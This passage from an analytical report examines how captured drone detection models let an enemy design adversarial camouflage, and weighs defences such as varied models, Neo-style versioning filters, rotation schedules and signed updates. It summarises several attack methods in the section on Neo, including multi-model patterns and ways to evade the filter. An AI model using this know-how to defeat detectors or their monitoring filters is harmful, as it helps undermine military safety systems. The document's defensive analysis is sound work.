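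The adversary's starting point also differs. Song's adversary holds the factory model, so the closest figure for VeilNN is 80 percent rather than 46. But the new models that produced the 7 to 17 percent figures were trained from scratch, while every VeilNN copy keeps much of the original. Song and colleagues found that models trained from scratch resisted attacks better than those retrained from the altered factory model, most clearly on handwritten digits.

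The higher rates are probably the better guide for an army that paints patterns on its vehicles, because the smallest possible change would stop working in haze or from a new camera angle, so the army has to use a larger one. If the variants share a structure and training data, t = 0.5 is therefore a more realistic assumption than t = 0.1. But a pattern that only just fools a second variant on a computer might fail outdoors. All these rates come from digital tests on classifiers, so they may not apply to detectors on drones.

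### When the adversary captures several variants

A force that loses many drones will lose several model variants. If it has ten equally common variants and the adversary recovers working models from ten drones at random, the adversary can expect to hold six or seven variants. Getting all ten would take 29 drones on average. If every unit had a different variant, the adversary could never collect them all, but each new one would still reveal something about the rest.

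The adversary can then search for one pattern that fools every model it holds, as with the change that hid the truck from both toy detectors. In the Magika study, the attackers trained their own extra models instead of capturing them. Each added model made their attacks transfer better, and with enough models the attacks worked almost as well as attacks designed on the target itself. Different structures and ways of reading the file only raised the number of models the attackers needed. Against models that read different parts of each file, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, using up to 4,096 models.

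Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a slower decline in protection when hostile customers pooled their copies. The attackers averaged the copies' outputs and kept only the examples that fooled every copy they held. Attacks on a new customer's copy became gradually more successful with each copy added to the pool.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same principle to vehicle camouflage. They compared the gradients of many detectors and picked four that differed strongly, including an old YOLO model and two transformers. They designed one pattern for a car in a driving simulator, viewed from 5 to 40 metres away, and tested it on detectors they had not used to design it. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the detector's confidence below 50 percent.

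Camouflage designed on one detector worked on that detector and its close relatives, but much less well on dissimilar ones. The pattern designed on all four detectors worked on a wider range of unfamiliar detectors than any earlier method in the comparison. Physical versions also fooled detectors in photographs taken from several angles and distances. The four detectors differed from one another much more than retrained copies of a single network would. A force whose variants share a structure should therefore expect that one pattern could fool most of them.

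Some of the study's findings also favour the defender. A car has a limited surface, and fooling different detectors may require opposite changes to the same door. When the researchers applied an older multi-model method to a set of very different detectors, it did worse than a good method that used only one. Their own method divides the surface into small patches and reconciles the conflicting changes in each. Variants that disagree strongly therefore still make the adversary's work harder after a capture, although Liu and colleagues have reduced the difficulty.

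Giving units different models could lose much of its benefit if the models are all adapted from one public backbone, because an enemy could attack them without capturing any. The variants may all share the weaknesses that Arakelyan and colleagues exploited using the backbone alone. Adapting each variant from a different backbone would be safer, because attacks rarely crossed between backbones in the tests by Pulfer and colleagues.

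Giving units different models might also help a force find out which model an enemy has captured. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that an adversarial example carries traces of the copy the attacker used to design it. If a new enemy camouflage pattern fooled variant 4 much more often than the others, the force could suspect that the enemy had captured variant 4.

### What variety costs

Altered copies are always slightly less accurate, but they protect the force only when the adversary uses a captured model. Suppose a shared model finds 90 of 100 ordinary vehicles, and each of ten variants finds 87. The adversary paints a share q of its vehicles with a pattern designed on a captured unit, and the pattern works as often as the table at the start shows for t = 0.5. The shared model then finds 90(1 − 0.9q) vehicles and the variants find 87(1 − 0.54q). The variants find more once q exceeds about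 9 percent, or about 5 percent if t = 0.1. A force that faces very few patterned vehicles would be better off with the single, more accurate model.

Each variant also needs testing. Laboratory tests are easy to repeat, because a detector that processes 67 frames a second can work through 10,000 stored pictures in two and a half minutes. Trials with real vehicles and crews take far longer, and nobody could run them for thousands of variants. Suppose each variant has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw that the laboratory tests miss. A force with one model has a 1 percent chance that every unit is flawed. A force with a hundred variants and independent flaws has a 63 percent chance of at least one flawed variant, but each flawed variant would affect only 1 percent of its units. Crews with a flawed variant would not know why their drones kept missing, but a commander might still prefer frequent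 small failures to a rare failure of the whole force.

Training on the unit adds a further risk because the unit has to carry the training pictures. An adversary who captured a drone could use them to train close copies of the force's other models. In RAND's test, such copies were almost as useful as the real weights. The force could avoid this risk by training each drone's model on a computer at the base and loading it before launch.

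The danger grows if a drone learns from what it films in flight. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik et al., USENIX Security 2026) describes a drone that updates its model while it follows enemy tanks. The enemy puts a distinctive marking on its tanks, and the drone gradually learns to rely on it. When the enemy removes the marking, the drone loses its target. The enemy can do this without access to the drone or its weights. Song's method avoids the problem because it retrains only on a fixed set of pictures from the factory.

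The force may also struggle to find out what went wrong, because the model that failed no longer matches the one it tested before launch. A drone's radio link is often too slow to send back the whole updated model. *FIRA* sends only the parts that matter most to the model's decisions, and in the experiments 5 percent of them was enough to detect the tampering. In 48 simulated crashes, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues correctly traced 95.8 percent to the tampered model. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have been enough. In the tank example, the version they rebuilt on the ground still got 98.59 percent of the pre-flight test pictures right.

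## Can a force recover by replacing the model after a capture?

Model rotation means replacing a fielded model with another, on a schedule or after a suspected capture. If the new model doesn't share the old one's weaknesses, an adversary who has studied a captured copy has to start again. The radar war of the 1940s is a precedent, because each side kept capturing the other's equipment and changing its own.

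### A captured night fighter

Before dawn on 13 July 1944, a German Ju 88 night fighter landed at RAF Woodbridge in Suffolk, almost out of fuel. Its crew had mistakenly flown in the opposite direction and thought they were near Berlin. Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge* reproduces the report that British air intelligence completed three days later. The aircraft carried a radar that worked at about 90 megahertz and a new receiver that homed in on Monica, the British tail radar that warned bomber crews of fighters approaching from behind.

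Heroes Of Our Time's *One of Our Junkers Has Landed*, a 2009 veterans' magazine article, reports that the German radar was immune to Window, the metal strips that British bombers dropped to confuse radars. By 23 July, ten days after the landing, the British had a new type of strip that worked. They took much longer to stop using Monica. Derek Jackson, an RAF officer and physicist, tested the captured receiver and found that it could pick up bombers from at least 45 miles away. Bomber Command didn't believe him, even after he repeated the test with a few Lancasters. Its commander ordered crews to switch Monica off or remove it only at the end of August, after a demonstration with more than 70 Lancasters.

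Monica is a close parallel to a shared model. Every aircraft in Bomber Command carried it, and Aircrew Remembered says that by March 1943 the Germans had taken sets from bombers they had shot down. By the end of that year they were using a receiver built to exploit it. The British must have assumed that the enemy examined wrecks, but they didn't know what the Germans had built as a result. They kept using Monica for about another eight months, including the seven weeks after a German aircraft carrying the receiver landed in Suffolk.

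The same war also included a replacement that worked. Martin Streetly, in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, a collection of talks from the RAF Historical Society, describes a device called Serrate that let British fighters home in on German night fighters' radars. Between June and September 1943, one squadron reported 1,180 contacts with it. In the summer of 1944 the Luftwaffe switched to the 90-megahertz radar, which Serrate could not pick up, and the squadron reported seven contacts in all of July. The British fielded new versions of Serrate before the war ended, so the change protected German fighters only temporarily.

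The Monica case differs from AI in several ways. Switching Monica off solved the problem completely, because the German receiver then had nothing to home in on and the bomber could still fly. A drone that attacks by itself needs its detector, so the force has to supply a substitute. A model retrained on the same pictures may have the same weaknesses as the old one, which is less of a problem for a radar moved to a new frequency. The Germans took about nine months to get from a captured Monica to a receiver in service, while Bayer and colleagues designed a patch against a hardened detector in 3.5 hours. But a crew can install new software on some drones in minutes, whereas the RAF had to change its equipment one aircraft at a time.

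### How fast can a force react?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND take their own lesson from the radar war. They argue that a force needs speed in recognising that the enemy has defeated a device, in withdrawing it and in issuing another. For AI systems they estimate how long each part of the response would take:

| Stage | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
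| Develop software fixes and new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Install the software | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest where a force could save time. Suppose it takes 30 days to notice an attack, ten to prepare a new model and one to install it. Halving the installation time would save half a day out of 41. Keeping a tested replacement ready would save ten days. Changing the model on a schedule would remove the need to notice the attack first.

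### Models on the shelf

RAND tested a simple way to have a replacement ready. The developer splits the training data into several parts and trains an independent model on each. The force fields one model and keeps the rest in reserve. When it has good reason to think an enemy has stolen the weights, it discards the fielded model and deploys another. The enemy still has full knowledge of the old model, but can use it only as a surrogate for attacking the new one.

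Splitting the training data gives each model less to learn from. In RAND's experiment with small photographs, the model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy under a black-box attack and 8 percent under a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the weights. When the researchers split the data three ways, each model kept only 10 to 12 percent under the same black-box attack. Shelving would therefore have raised the force's accuracy under attack by two to four percentage points after a leak, but lowered it by six to eight points before one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting the data may make sense only when a white-box attack is very likely.

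A force that loses drones every week may well be in that position, but the benefit could be even smaller than in RAND's figures, because the black-box attacker in the experiment had guessed the network's structure wrongly. An attacker who had captured the first model from the shelf would know the structure of the others.

Instead of splitting the data, the developer could train every model on all of it, each from a different random start. In the previous section's studies of such models, from 5 to 70 percent of attacks on one model also worked on another, so different random starts alone are an unreliable defence.

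### How Neo works

Neo, which Shan and colleagues designed, replaces leaked models without new task data. It accepts that many attacks on an old version will also work on the new one, and tries to recognise them. It has four steps:

1. The owner trains several versions of a model from scratch. Each learns from all the task pictures plus some unrelated, hidden ones, which the owner files under the existing labels. One version might learn to call stop signs "truck", and another to call speed-limit signs "truck". Every label gets its own kind of hidden picture.
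2. The owner deploys one version and stores the training data and hidden pictures offline.
3. When that version leaks, the owner retires it and deploys the next, along with a filter that contains the leaked version.
4. The filter runs every input through both versions. It flags an input that fits the leaked version much better than the new one.

An image generator supplies the hidden pictures, so the owner can make a large number of versions. In training, the software looks for weights that

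minimise (loss on the task pictures) + λ × (loss on the hidden pictures),

where λ sets how much the hidden pictures count. The versions learn to agree on ordinary pictures, but they differ in how they respond to unusual ones, including adversarial examples.

The filter exploits this difference. An adversary who searches for the best attack on the leaked version finds an input that suits that version's quirks, and it is unlikely to suit the new version's quirks equally well. For an input x, the filter takes the label y that the new version gives and calculates

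gap = the largest value of L(F_new(x), y) − L(F_old(x), y) over all leaked versions.

L is the loss, which is small when a version is confident of y. Suppose the leaked version is 99.9 percent confident that a painted sheet is a tank, and the new version is only 40 percent confident, though "tank" is still its top label. With the common logarithmic formula, the losses are 0.001 and 0.92, so the gap is about 0.92. For a real tank, the two versions might be 95 and 93 percent confident, a gap of 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the sheet but not the real tank. In practice, the owner sets the threshold from ordinary pictures by choosing how many false alarms to accept.

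Shan and colleagues analyzed two linear models that differ only in their offsets. They proved that an attack on one either fails on the other or works but, with high probability, leaves a gap that grows with the difference between the offsets. Real networks are not linear, so the evidence for Neo is mainly experimental.

### How many leaks can Neo survive?

The researchers tested Neo on four image classification tasks, including faces and skin cancer, against attackers who tried to make the model give a particular wrong label. Attacks succeeded 97.2 percent of the time against the leaked version and 86.6 percent of the time against the next version, without the filter, so changing the weights alone achieved very little. When set to raise false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary pictures, the filter caught more than 99 percent of the attacks after a single leak. Training on the hidden pictures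 reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point.

Protection weakens with each further leak because the attacker can search for one input that fools all the leaked versions at once. Such an input fits each of them less closely. With one type of attack on small photographs, the average gap fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven. At a gap of 1.62, the new version gives the wrong label about a fifth of the leaked version's confidence, and at 0.60 it gives more than half. After seven leaks, the filter caught 81 percent of the attacks.

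Shan and colleagues therefore introduced the "number of breaches recoverable", which is how many times an owner can replace a leaked model before attacks built on the leaked versions defeat the next one. They counted a new version as defeated when more than 20 percent of attacks succeeded. If a model is already vulnerable after its first leak, the number is 0. Neo averaged between 7.1 and 10.9, depending on the task and the attack. If the owner tolerated no false alarms, the average fell to about four.

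For comparison, the researchers adapted several methods for training groups of dissimilar models by deploying the models one at a time. The paper says these adapted ensembles recovered from fewer than one breach, but its detailed results range from 0.1 to 1.8 breaches. TRS, one of the joint training methods from the previous section, stayed below 1 throughout. Either way, Neo lasted several times longer than the ensembles.

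Neo's designers also tested it against seven attacks that took the filter into account. Such an attack must be strong enough to work on an unknown version, but not fitted so closely to the old ones that the filter detects it. One attack deliberately moved away from the best solution on the leaked version. It evaded the filter in 37 percent of the cases where it fooled the new version, but fooled the new version less than 36 percent of the time.

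Attackers did better when they altered the leaked versions before designing the attack. Deleting 30 percent of the weights at random and retraining briefly lowered the number of recoverable breaches to about 5.5. Trying to erase the influence of the hidden pictures and training in new ones lowered it by up to 1.7, to 5.4 for small photographs. Shan and colleagues expect that someone could design stronger attacks, and defences that looked good in their designers' own tests have often failed later. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) develops the same approach of using hidden data to make successive versions.

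### Neo on a drone

Neo is meant for a model that runs on a company's server. An attacker who breaks in gets the current version, but once the owner replaces it, the attacker can send only a limited number of queries to the new one until the next break-in. A military force runs its model on the drones themselves, so the enemy gets the new version with the next drone that comes down intact and can then query it on a bench without limit.

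The filter adds to the problem because it contains every version that has already leaked. An enemy that captures one drone after the seventh replacement gets the current model and the seven before it. If that enemy already had the earlier seven, it would gain only the current one, but a new opponent, or an ally of the first, would gain all eight.

Running all those models also takes time. In the tests, seven leaks raised the processing time for a small picture from 5 to 35 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The robot computer described earlier, which ran one plain detector at 67 frames a second, could run eight at only about eight frames a second. A force could drop the oldest versions from the filter, but attacks on those versions might then work again.

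False alarms also matter more on a drone, which has to decide within seconds whether to break off, than on a server, which can reject a suspicious request. At 30 frames a second, a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms a second. The software could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but successive frames look so similar that false alarms would tend to come in runs.

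That might be acceptable for decoys, since the safe response to a suspicious tank is to leave it alone. Hidden vehicles are harder because Neo checks the label that the new version gives, and a detector that misses a tank gives no label to check. The filter would have to test whether the leaked version had suspiciously high confidence that a patch of grass was empty, and most of every picture is empty. The experiments did not cover hidden vehicles or patterns on physical objects.

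Neo also assumes that the attacker can't easily get a similar model elsewhere. That assumption would not hold for a detector adapted from a public backbone, because an enemy can download the backbone and attack it without any leak.

### How often to change the model

Suppose a force loses 200 drones a week, and the enemy gets a readable model from 2 percent of them. That makes four a week, so the enemy gets its first readable copy of a new version after 1.75 days on average. If the enemy then needs ten days to design, print and distribute a pattern, the pattern is ready an average of 11.75 days after the version enters service. A force that replaces its model every 14 days would be exposed for about two days in each cycle. With a 7-day cycle it would not be exposed, because each version would be replaced before the enemy finished the pattern designed for it.

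Captures happen at random, so the average exposure is slightly different from the exposure after an average wait. If D is the length of the cycle minus the time the enemy needs, and m is the average wait for a readable copy, then

average exposure = D − m(1 − e^(−D/m)),

or zero if D is negative. For the 14-day cycle this gives 2.4 days. The table varies the assumptions, all of which are illustrative.

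| Share of lost drones with a readable model | Time the enemy needs | Exposure in a 14-day cycle | Exposure in a 7-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 days | 2.4 days (17%) | None |
| 2% | 3 days | 9.3 days (66%) | 2.4 days (35%) |
| 2% | 1 day | 11.3 days (80%) | 4.3 days (62%) |
| 0.2% | 10 days | 0.4 days (3%) | None |
| 0.2% | 3 days | 2.8 days (20%) | 0.4 days (6%) |
| 0.2% | 1 day | 3.8 days (27%) | 0.9 days (13%) |

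The enemy's speed makes the most difference. Designing a patch can take hours, so most of the ten days would go on printing, testing and getting the pattern onto vehicles. If an army could do all this in three days, a force that replaced its model weekly would be exposed a third of the time. Better hardware protection also helps. Against a three-day attack, a force with a 14-day cycle is exposed 66 percent of the time. Halving the cycle cuts that to 35 percent, while encryption or erasure that left a tenth as many models readable would cut it to 20 percent without any extra versions.

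The table's figures also hold only if a pattern stops working as soon as the force changes its model. Suppose a pattern works 90 percent of the time on the version it was designed for and 50 percent of the time on later ones. Once the enemy has its first pattern, its patterns work about 57 percent of the time on average against a force with the original 14-day cycle, and a 7-day cycle only lowers this to 50 percent. If old patterns work 10 percent of the time on later versions, the averages are 24 percent for the 14-day cycle and 10 percent for the 7-day cycle. In Neo's tests without the filter, old attacks still worked 87 percent of the time, and at that rate even a daily change would be almost pointless. A force should therefore measure how well old attacks work on its new versions before it spends money changing them faster.

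Frequent changes also use up a limited supply of versions. With four readable captures a week, a version has about a 2 percent chance of getting through a week without leaking. If a system like Neo can recover from seven leaks, the force has eight useful versions, which last 16 weeks if it replaces the model every 14 days and eight weeks if it does so every 7 days. After that it needs a larger change, such as a new backbone or a lot of new data. Ordinary updates are unlikely to be enough, since further training on the same task barely weakened the stronger attacks that Hong and colleagues tested.

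### Testing every new version

Replacing the model every week requires 52 versions a year. If each has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw that laboratory tests miss, the chance of at least one flawed version in a year is 41 percent, compared with 23 percent for a 14-day cycle. A flaw in a rotated model affects every unit until someone notices it, whereas a flaw in one of several variants fielded together affects only the units running that variant.

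The force could send each new version to 5 percent of its units for a few days first. This would catch the worst flaws, but some of those units would be lost, so the enemy might get a copy before most of the force did.

Preparing versions well in advance leaves more time for field trials. Neo's designers trained 100 versions for each of their tasks before they simulated any leaks, and a force could test a similar stock before it needed a replacement. But stored models go out of date. If the enemy introduces a vehicle in March, the training data for a detector built in January won't include pictures of it. Adding them means retraining and retesting every unused version.

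### When nobody notices the capture

RAND's shelf and Neo both depend on the owner learning of a leak. A company may find traces of a break-in in its server logs. A force that loses 200 drones a week can't inspect the wrecks, so it doesn't know which four left the enemy with a readable model. It can reasonably assume that every version leaks soon after reaching the front, and replace its models on a fixed schedule, but it would still want to know whether the enemy had turned a captured model into a working attack.

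Mistaking a decoy for a real vehicle is an easier error to notice than missing a hidden one. A drone that blows up a plywood tank may leave video of the result, and RAND points out that such false detections give the defender examples to train on immediately. An attack that hides vehicles produces no such record, so Zhang and colleagues consider the defender at a disadvantage. They recommend that staff monitor the software for patterns of failure.

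A force can check for an attack by having staff search a sample of video by hand and count the vehicles the detector missed. Suppose the detector normally misses 10 percent of vehicles. The enemy then puts a pattern on a tenth of its vehicles, and the detector misses 90 percent of those. The overall miss rate rises to 18 percent. In a sample of 100 vehicles, the staff would expect 18 misses instead of 10. Without an attack, 18 or more misses would occur only about 1 percent of the time. But if one picture in 50 shows a vehicle, the staff would have to look through about 5,000 pictures to find 100 vehicles, and a smaller sample might not distinguish an attack from bad luck.

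More misses don't prove that the enemy has the model. Fog, new vehicles or ordinary nets could also cause them. In late summer 1944, the RAF became convinced that the Germans were jamming one type of fighter radar and retuned all the sets in one group to a new frequency. According to Streetly, this didn't help, because the Germans had not been jamming them. A force that replaces its model after every bad week would make the same mistake and use up good versions.

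It is just as hard to tell whether a countermeasure has worked. In another talk in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, the historian Alfred Price says such analysis means "trying to deduce reasons why things did not happen". He describes the British response to X-Gerät, a radio beam system that guided German bombers. After the heavy raid on Coventry in November 1940, the British examined a captured receiver, found that their jammer was sending the wrong tone and corrected it. Later raids did less damage, and British intelligence credited the correction. Decades later, German radio operators told Price that they didn't remember hearing any jamming. He concluded that Coventry suffered so badly because of a full moon, clear weather, old timbered buildings and weak defences.

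A force could avoid part of this problem by running the old and new models on the same recorded video. If the old model misses vehicles that the new one finds, and the two had done equally well on earlier video, the enemy has probably adapted to the old model, since weather would tend to affect both. This comparison fails when the attack also fools the new model.

The enemy may also hold an attack back. Britain and Germany both had metal strips like Window before Britain first used them in July 1943, and both hesitated. RAND expects that a defender who discovers a particular attack could easily train against it, so an army with a pattern that hides its tanks might likewise save it for a major offensive. Spot checks would find nothing until the offensive began. Scheduled changes help by making it risky to wait, since the pattern may no longer work when the army needs it.

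Even a suspected capture can make crews stop trusting a model. Price reports that British jamming rarely drowned out Knickebein, an earlier German beam system, but German crews learned from it that the British knew where the beams were. Most crews then refused to fly along them over enemy territory for fear of night fighters. Drone crews who hear that the enemy has their model might likewise stop using it, even if no attack exists. RAND suggests that changes in tactics and procedures could deal with this kind of distrust, and crews might also need to see evidence that a replacement works.

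### Units that miss the update

RAND's estimate that a software update takes hours applies to units that someone can reach. Drones in a warehouse, sealed munitions and sensors without a network connection keep their old model until someone visits them or they come back for maintenance. If a quarter of the units still running the old model are updated each day, 13 percent will still have it after a week. If a new version came out every 7 days, some units would be two or three versions behind.

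Units that still run the captured version remain as vulnerable as before. Suppose a pattern fools the captured version 90 percent of the time and the new one 10 percent of the time. A force that has updated 80 percent of its units would have 26 percent of all its units fooled on average, compared with 10 percent if it had updated every unit. The outdated units account for most of those fooled.

Strike drones are convenient to update because a crew handles each one shortly before launch. If the crew loads the model then, a drone that has spent three months in storage still flies with the current version. The enemy also wouldn't get the model by capturing drones in a warehouse or truck. But the crew then needs a computer with the latest version close to the front, and the enemy could capture that computer.

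Replacing the model on an unattended sensor is more difficult. Ukraine's Zvook acoustic stations receive new software remotely, but a sensor that stays silent to avoid detection can't confirm that it has received an update. The force could load several versions in advance and have the sensor switch between them on set dates. An enemy who read its storage would then get the future versions too, unless the sensor needed a key from outside to unlock each one. A short radio message with a key is easier to deliver than a whole model, and the sensor can receive it without transmitting.

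Mixed versions cause trouble for commanders too. Two drones on the same mission may classify the same truck differently because one has an older model. To find out why a drone missed its target, investigators need to know which version it carried, so the force has to record the version on every unit.

### Protecting the updates

The enemy could also exploit the updates themselves. An enemy that could install its own software through them could disable the whole force without designing any camouflage, and one that could read them would get every new version on the day of its release.

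Digital signatures protect fairly well against forged updates. The force signs each model with a secret key that stays at its base, and a unit needs only the matching public key to check the signature, so capturing a unit does not let the enemy sign a model. However, the signing computer becomes an extremely valuable target, because whoever controls it can update every drone.

Secrecy is harder to maintain, because a unit must be able to decrypt what it receives. If all units use the same decryption key, an enemy who extracts it from one wreck can read every later broadcast, and rotation achieves nothing. If each unit has its own key, the force can exclude units it has lost. It would have to exclude 200 a week in the earlier example, and a drone that disappeared might keep its access until somebody reported it missing. Loading models by cable before launch avoids broadcasting them, but works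 only for units that crews can reach.

The enemy could also record an old update and send it again. The signature would be genuine, so the units would go back to a version for which the enemy already has a pattern. To prevent this, each unit can store its current version number and refuse anything lower. A force that has to withdraw a faulty new model can still return to an older one by signing it again with a higher number, though the enemy has probably had time to study the older model.
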